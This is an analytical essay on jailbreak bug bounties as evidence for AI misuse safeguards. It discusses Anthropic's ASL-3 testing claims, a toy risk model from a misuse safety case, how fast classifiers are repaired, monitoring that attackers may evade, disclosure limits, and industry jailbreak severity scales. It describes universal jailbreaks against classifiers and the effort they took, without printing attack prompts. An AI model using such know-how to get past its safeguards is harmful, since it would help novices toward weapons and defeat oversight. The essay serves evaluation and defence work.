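AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) is a set of protections for models that can, or might, significantly help people with a basic scientific education obtain, make or use weapons of mass destruction. Anthropic's policy at the time required measures that made the company "robust to persistent attempts to misuse" such abilities, and set seven criteria. Bounty programs supplied evidence for four of them: testing by attackers, layered defenses, fast repair and monitoring.

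Anthropic wrote that nobody could estimate misuse risk from solid real-world statistics. It therefore interpreted the policy as requiring significant obstacles on the most likely paths to harm. Under this interpretation, successful jailbreaks don't block a release if they are rare, hard to find and quickly fixed.

Bounty results need careful wording because they can depend on how much detail an answer must contain to count. Anthropic wrote that in more than 3,000 hours nobody had found a universal jailbreak that worked "at a similar level of detail to an unguarded model across most target queries". This is true at full detail, where no 2024 report got more than five of the ten questions answered, but at half detail nine reports got at least seven answered.

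Anthropic also warned that the bounty had tested an older system. The production classifiers were smaller, and the company wanted them to block fewer harmless requests, so they might be easier to beat. To compare the two systems, Anthropic replayed successful attacks from earlier bounty testing. The older system blocked 93.1 percent of them and the release candidate blocked 98.3 percent. This is good evidence about old attacks but weaker evidence about new ones, because an attacker facing the new classifiers would change the prompts until something worked.

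Anthropic reported that the four people or teams who passed all eight questions in its public demonstration of February 2025 each needed at least 33 hours, and 50 on average. Those who had passed seven questions needed at least three more hours to pass the last. Anthropic also reported that unrestricted answers were "consistently" much more detailed than the jailbroken answers that passed, but in its own figures for the second question, jailbroken answers averaged 4.8 points and unrestricted ones 4.4. Across all eight questions, jailbroken answers scored about 69 percent as high as unrestricted ones. Attackers moved on as soon as they passed a question, so they might have scored higher if they had kept going.

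Anthropic reported that its tests just before release, which included a bounty, found "a small number of potentially effective jailbreaks" and said it had a remedy for each. It did not give the number of jailbreaks or the hours spent testing. The bounty used Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so these may be the 13 high-risk finds that Cunningham and colleagues later reported. If so, "a small number" describes the results for a system that participants had completely broken four times.

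Anthropic also tested whether one jailbreak would help a novice. It asked 24 people with scientific training but no biology experience to plan how to acquire an infectious virus. Eight had only web search, eight had an unguarded model, and eight had a guarded model with a tool that applied an expert's jailbreak. The jailbreak group did no better than the web search group, while the group with the unguarded model did significantly better than both. With eight people in each group, the trial could have missed a moderate benefit, and Anthropic cautioned that other jailbreaks might reduce a model's abilities less. The trial is still valuable because it measured people's plans, not only the model's answers as a bounty does.

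Anthropic concluded, without showing a calculation, that highly effective public jailbreaks would probably be available on "1 day out of 5–10, or less". If a repair takes five days, the estimate implies one new public jailbreak every 25 to 50 days. The estimate is reassuring only if people need continual help from the model, as Anthropic assumes. A two-month project would include 6 to 12 days with a working jailbreak, and someone who could save up questions for those days would lose little by waiting.

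Later statements have been shorter, and some support very little.

| Statement | Wording about the testing | What it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic on the 2024 bounty | No universal jailbreak in over 3,000 hours | Practised attackers rarely got full detail from a strict prototype |
| Anthropic on tests before the ASL-3 release | A small number of potentially effective jailbreaks | People could beat the system, at an unknown rate |
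| Anthropic on Claude Fable 5, 2026 | No universal jailbreak in over 1,000 hours | A loose limit for hacking tasks, mostly from an older model |
| OpenAI on GPT-6 Astra, 2026 | "Rigorous internal and external jailbreak testing" | Testing took place |

### Turning testers' hours into a risk estimate

Anthropic's argument does not convert hours of testing into an estimate of risk. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to do this. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. This one concerns novices, defined as people with little relevant experience and less than $30,000.

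Experts first write a set of harmful requests that represents a whole project. Testers then try to get the model to answer them, and the developer records each tester's hours and number of successful requests. When the developer would normally ban a tester, it tells them so but leaves the account open, and adds to the tester's hours the time a banned person would need to get a new account. A second team measures that time separately.

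The next step estimates how the extra hours affect would-be attackers. Let Q be the number of requests a person makes per hour of project work with an unguarded model, and E(r) the hours needed to get r requests past the safeguards. If p_pre(t) is the chance of success after t hours with an unguarded model, the chance with a guarded one, p_post, follows from

p_post(r/Q + E(r)) = p_pre(r/Q)

A person with r answers has made the same progress as with an unguarded model but has spent E(r) more hours. Many people will give up before spending that long. The developer subtracts the number of successes expected without the release from the number expected with it, and multiplies the result by the expected damage per success.

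The values below are invented, and the example counts successful attacks without estimating damage.

| Input | Value | Who supplies it |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts a year | 100 | Threat experts |
| Hours before a person gives up | 200 for 60% of people, 500 for 30%, 1,000 for 10% | Threat experts |
| Chance of success without the model | 0.025% per 100 hours | Threat experts |
| Chance with an unguarded model | 0.1% per 100 hours | Capability tests |
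| Requests to the model | One per ten hours of project work | Capability tests |
| Effort to get past the safeguards | 20 hours per request | Bounty participants or hired testers |
| Highest acceptable risk | 0.05 extra successes a year | The developer |

The average person works 370 hours on an attempt. Without the model, 100 such attempts produce about 0.09 successes a year. An unguarded model raises that to 0.37, an increase of about 0.28. With the safeguards, each request takes 30 hours instead of ten, so people make a third of the progress and the attempts produce 0.12 successes a year. The guarded model therefore adds 0.03, which is below the limit, so the developer can release it.

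A bounty supplies only one of the seven inputs, but the result is very sensitive to it.

| What testers find | Extra successes a year | One every |
|---|---|---|
| No effective safeguards | 0.28 | 3.6 years |
| 10 hours per request | 0.09 | 11 years |
| 20 hours per request | 0.03 | 32 years |
| A universal jailbreak after 50 hours, then no further effort | 0.23 | 4.4 years |
| The same, with three more hours per request | 0.15 | 6.5 years |

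The last row uses the times from the 2025 demonstration, on the assumption that every novice could find what four winners out of 339 serious participants found. This greatly overstates the risk, which is acceptable because the method is meant to set an upper limit.

The method uses partial successes, which show how many hours each answer took, rather than the result "no universal jailbreak". Anthropic could draw such curves from its logs and graded reports, but outsiders can't do so from its published totals.

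If getting past the safeguards takes more than 30 hours per request in this example, the formula makes attackers appear less successful with the guarded model than with no model. A sensible attacker would stop using the model, so the developer should count the extra risk as zero, not negative.

### The trigger for action

Clymer and colleagues pair the estimate with three rules. The developer releases a model only if the estimated risk is below the limit. It keeps testing after release, with testers who may search the internet and buy jailbreaks on black markets. If the estimate is heading above the limit, it repairs the safeguards or restricts access within a month.

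They choose one month arbitrarily and then test it by simulating the sudden release of a universal jailbreak to everyone. In their illustration, risk takes three months to pass the limit because new projects need time to succeed, so a month is short enough. The invented example above leaves less time. If the risk rose steadily from 0.03 to 0.28 over six months, it would pass 0.05 after about two weeks. A developer that releases a model just below its limit therefore needs to respond faster than one with a wide margin.

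Anthropic's commitments are looser. If something materially weakens its argument, a senior official must investigate and take appropriate action within 30 days, but the company calls its listed measures examples rather than commitments.

The method follows guidance published in February 2025 by the UK AI Security Institute, where several of the paper's contributors work. As Clymer and colleagues apply it, the developer first specifies the attacker and the harm it wants to prevent, then describes its safeguards. The third and fourth steps concern testing, which includes bounties, and the fifth turns the evidence into an argument. The institute also warns that safeguards can become less effective after release as more people attack them, which is a reason to repeat the tests.

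Clymer and colleagues call their calculation a "toy model with highly uncertain parameters", and it works badly for harms that need only a few requests. Most of its inputs are judgments that no test can confirm. Anthropic's refusal to state an overall probability is therefore reasonable, but its estimate of one day in five to ten also depends on judgment. Writing the inputs down at least lets a critic replace one and recalculate. If a public jailbreak raised the example's risk to its unguarded level on one day in ten, the average risk would be about 0.06, which is above the limit.

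### Before the launch or all year

The results of a bounty that ends before a launch can change the launch. In May 2025 Anthropic closed its second private bounty four days before it moved participants to Claude Opus 4. Four days is a short time to repair a safeguard, though it may be enough for a simple flaw. Anthropic said it could train a new classifier in 30 to 40 minutes and evaluate it in one or two hours, though it might take days to reach customers. A flaw that required a new design would take weeks or months to fix.

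The speed of repair also matters for a standing program, and Anthropic used old bounty data to test it. It divided about 16,000 prompts from the 2024 bounty by date, generated variations of the earlier ones and trained a classifier on them. The success rate of the later prompts fell from 11 to 0.53 percent. The same training raised the share of questions blocked by mistake in a graduate-level biology set from 17.9 to 21.5 percent. This suggests that participants often reused similar methods, which makes known attacks quick to block. Anthropic acknowledges that a new kind of attack would be harder to block.

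A standing bounty tests the system customers use and can catch attacks that nobody knew about at launch. But the system keeps changing, so each version gets less testing. If participants spend 3,000 hours on one system and find nothing, the upper limit on the rate of discovery is about one per 1,000 hours. If they divide those hours equally among three successive systems and find nothing, the limit for each is only about one per 333 hours, unless the systems are similar enough to combine their results.

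Anthropic's standing bounty program now sometimes includes targeted tests of classifiers the company hopes to launch. Clymer and colleagues prefer continuous testing and suggest that a bounty could provide it. A program that starts only after a model's release can't provide evidence for the decision to release that model, but it can provide evidence for keeping the model available.

### Bounties and monitoring

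By monitoring ordinary use, a developer can observe people who would never enter a bounty, such as the working scientists in Anthropic's September 2026 misuse report. But it has to wait for attacks and can count only those its systems recognize. A bounty produces attacks on demand, and participants report the ones that worked.

These reports can be used to test the monitoring. Anthropic said it would run its monitoring classifiers on bounty traffic to assess how well they identify people who get past the defenses. Suppose participants report 20 successful jailbreaks and the monitoring flags 18, or 90 percent. At that rate, if three people then used jailbreaks on the ordinary service, the monitoring would have a 0.1 percent chance of missing all three, so a month without alarms would be very reassuring.

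That calculation assumes that criminals are as easy to detect as bounty participants, who have no need to hide. If the detection rate for criminals is only 30 percent, monitoring would miss all three about a third of the time. Clymer and colleagues would therefore penalize testers whose behavior would have led to a ban. OpenAI's rule that a winning prompt must not trigger moderation also gives participants a reason to avoid detection. Neither Anthropic's 2025 report nor its program page gives a detection rate.

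Anthropic also pays outside firms to watch forums and black markets for jailbreaks, and it accepts reports of jailbreaks found on public sites. It uses this information to check the bounty program too. If jailbreaks sell for more than the bounty pays, or too few people are taking part, the company may raise its rewards or recruit more widely.

Clymer and colleagues would go further and have the developer buy jailbreaks on black markets whenever a novice could afford them. They set a novice's limit at $30,000. The top reward in Anthropic's 2025 report was $26,000, but its current top reward of $35,000 and OpenAI's of $50,000 both exceed that limit. A seller accepted into either company's program would therefore earn more there than from a lone novice.

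### What outsiders can check

Under the non-disclosure terms, participants need the developer's permission to publicly dispute its account of the results, such as a claim that nobody succeeded. Anthropic also removed sensitive and proprietary material from its 2025 report, including details of its threat models, so readers can't judge whether the test questions cover the steps a novice would find hardest.

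An outsider who reads only OpenAI's invitations and its safety overview for GPT-6 Astra can't tell whether its prizes went unclaimed.

There are good safety reasons for much of this secrecy. A list of the most important questions would help someone planning a weapon, and a working jailbreak might work on other companies' models. Publishing the questions would also weaken later tests, because developers could train their safeguards on them, even by accident. Clymer and colleagues recommend hiding the questions even from the staff who build the safeguards.

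These reasons don't apply to the number of active participants, the hours they worked or the total payout, all of which Anthropic published for 2024 without revealing a usable attack. They also don't apply to the number of questions, the pass mark, the best partial score or the reports that reviewers excluded. With these figures, outsiders could calculate their own limit on the discovery rate and see whether a null result came from 5,000 hours of work or 50. The figures could show criminals which company has the weakest safeguards, but they can also find that out by trying several models.

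Outside testers already publish estimates of how hard models are to break. FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (July 2026) estimates the cost of breaking four models. A universal jailbreak, meaning an attack that worked in every harmful domain tested, cost $58 to develop for xAI's Grok 4.5. The testers found none for Claude Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and estimated that finding one would probably cost more than $14,000. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* reports the chance that a single attempt gets past a model's biology safeguards. It covers 54 models, and its test items are private. In November 2026, the chance was 6.2 percent for Google's Gemini 4 Neon. Gray Swan also runs contests for developers, so it isn't wholly independent of them, but it publishes results for competing companies on the same scale.

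Such figures also need checking against later findings. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* reports that a universal jailbreak has since got GPT-5.6 Sol to help with cyberattacks. The leaderboard recorded only that its testers hadn't found one, so the two results are consistent, but the later finding shows how quickly a null result can become out of date. AI Frontiers argues that developers should give outside researchers effective ways to report what they find, which an invitation-only bounty doesn't do by itself.

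### A shared scale for jailbreaks

Companies also need a common scale for how serious a jailbreak is. After Fable 5 was suspended in June 2026, Anthropic announced that it was drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. Poireault (2026) reports in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* that the companies also wanted a standard definition of a universal jailbreak.

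Anthropic published its own early draft of a severity scale for jailbreaks in July, covering only hacking. It scores a jailbreak on four things: how far it takes attackers beyond their existing tools, how many kinds of task it works on, how little effort it takes to use, and how easily others could obtain it. The total score determines a level from 0 to 4, and each level is several times as serious as the one below. Reviewers can raise the level but not lower it. A jailbreak that gives attackers nothing they lacked gets level 0 regardless of its other scores.

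A jailbreak that wins a bounty could receive a low rating on this draft's scale. A bounty grader compares the answer with what the same model would say without safeguards, whereas the scale compares it with what attackers can already get elsewhere. A technique also scores zero for discoverability if a trusted reporter keeps it confidential. The rating would rise if the technique leaked, so a developer that relied on a low rating would depend on the reporter to keep the technique secret.

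The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and OpenAI, released version 1.0 of a Jailbreak Rating Framework in November 2026. According to Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks*, the framework scores much the same four qualities from zero to three and combines the scores into a rating from low to critical. To get the top score for scope, a jailbreak must work in at least two unrelated categories of cyberattack without specific redesign. The bounties set a much higher standard for a universal jailbreak.

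Tom's Hardware calls the two documents strikingly similar but couldn't confirm that the Forum based its draft on Anthropic's. The Forum invited comments until 21 December 2026 and advised against relying on the framework before then. Kumari, in *Explained*, says the framework is meant to help developers decide which weaknesses need attention.

Both scales rate a jailbreak by how much it adds to the tools available at the time. If Grok 4.5 gives the same help after a $58 attack, a bypass of a better-protected model adds little and rates low. This is a sound way to decide which flaw to fix first. But using it to decide whether to release a model would let each developer justify a release by pointing to the weakest competitor, and safeguards could deteriorate across the industry without any jailbreak receiving a high rating.

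Neither scale covers biology, the subject of most of the private bounties. Extending them would be difficult because it is harder to measure how much a jailbreak adds in biology. A security researcher can run a jailbroken model's exploit against test software to see whether it works, but nobody can safely check a weapons protocol that way. A biology scale would have to depend on expert judgment and on trials like Anthropic's with 24 novices.
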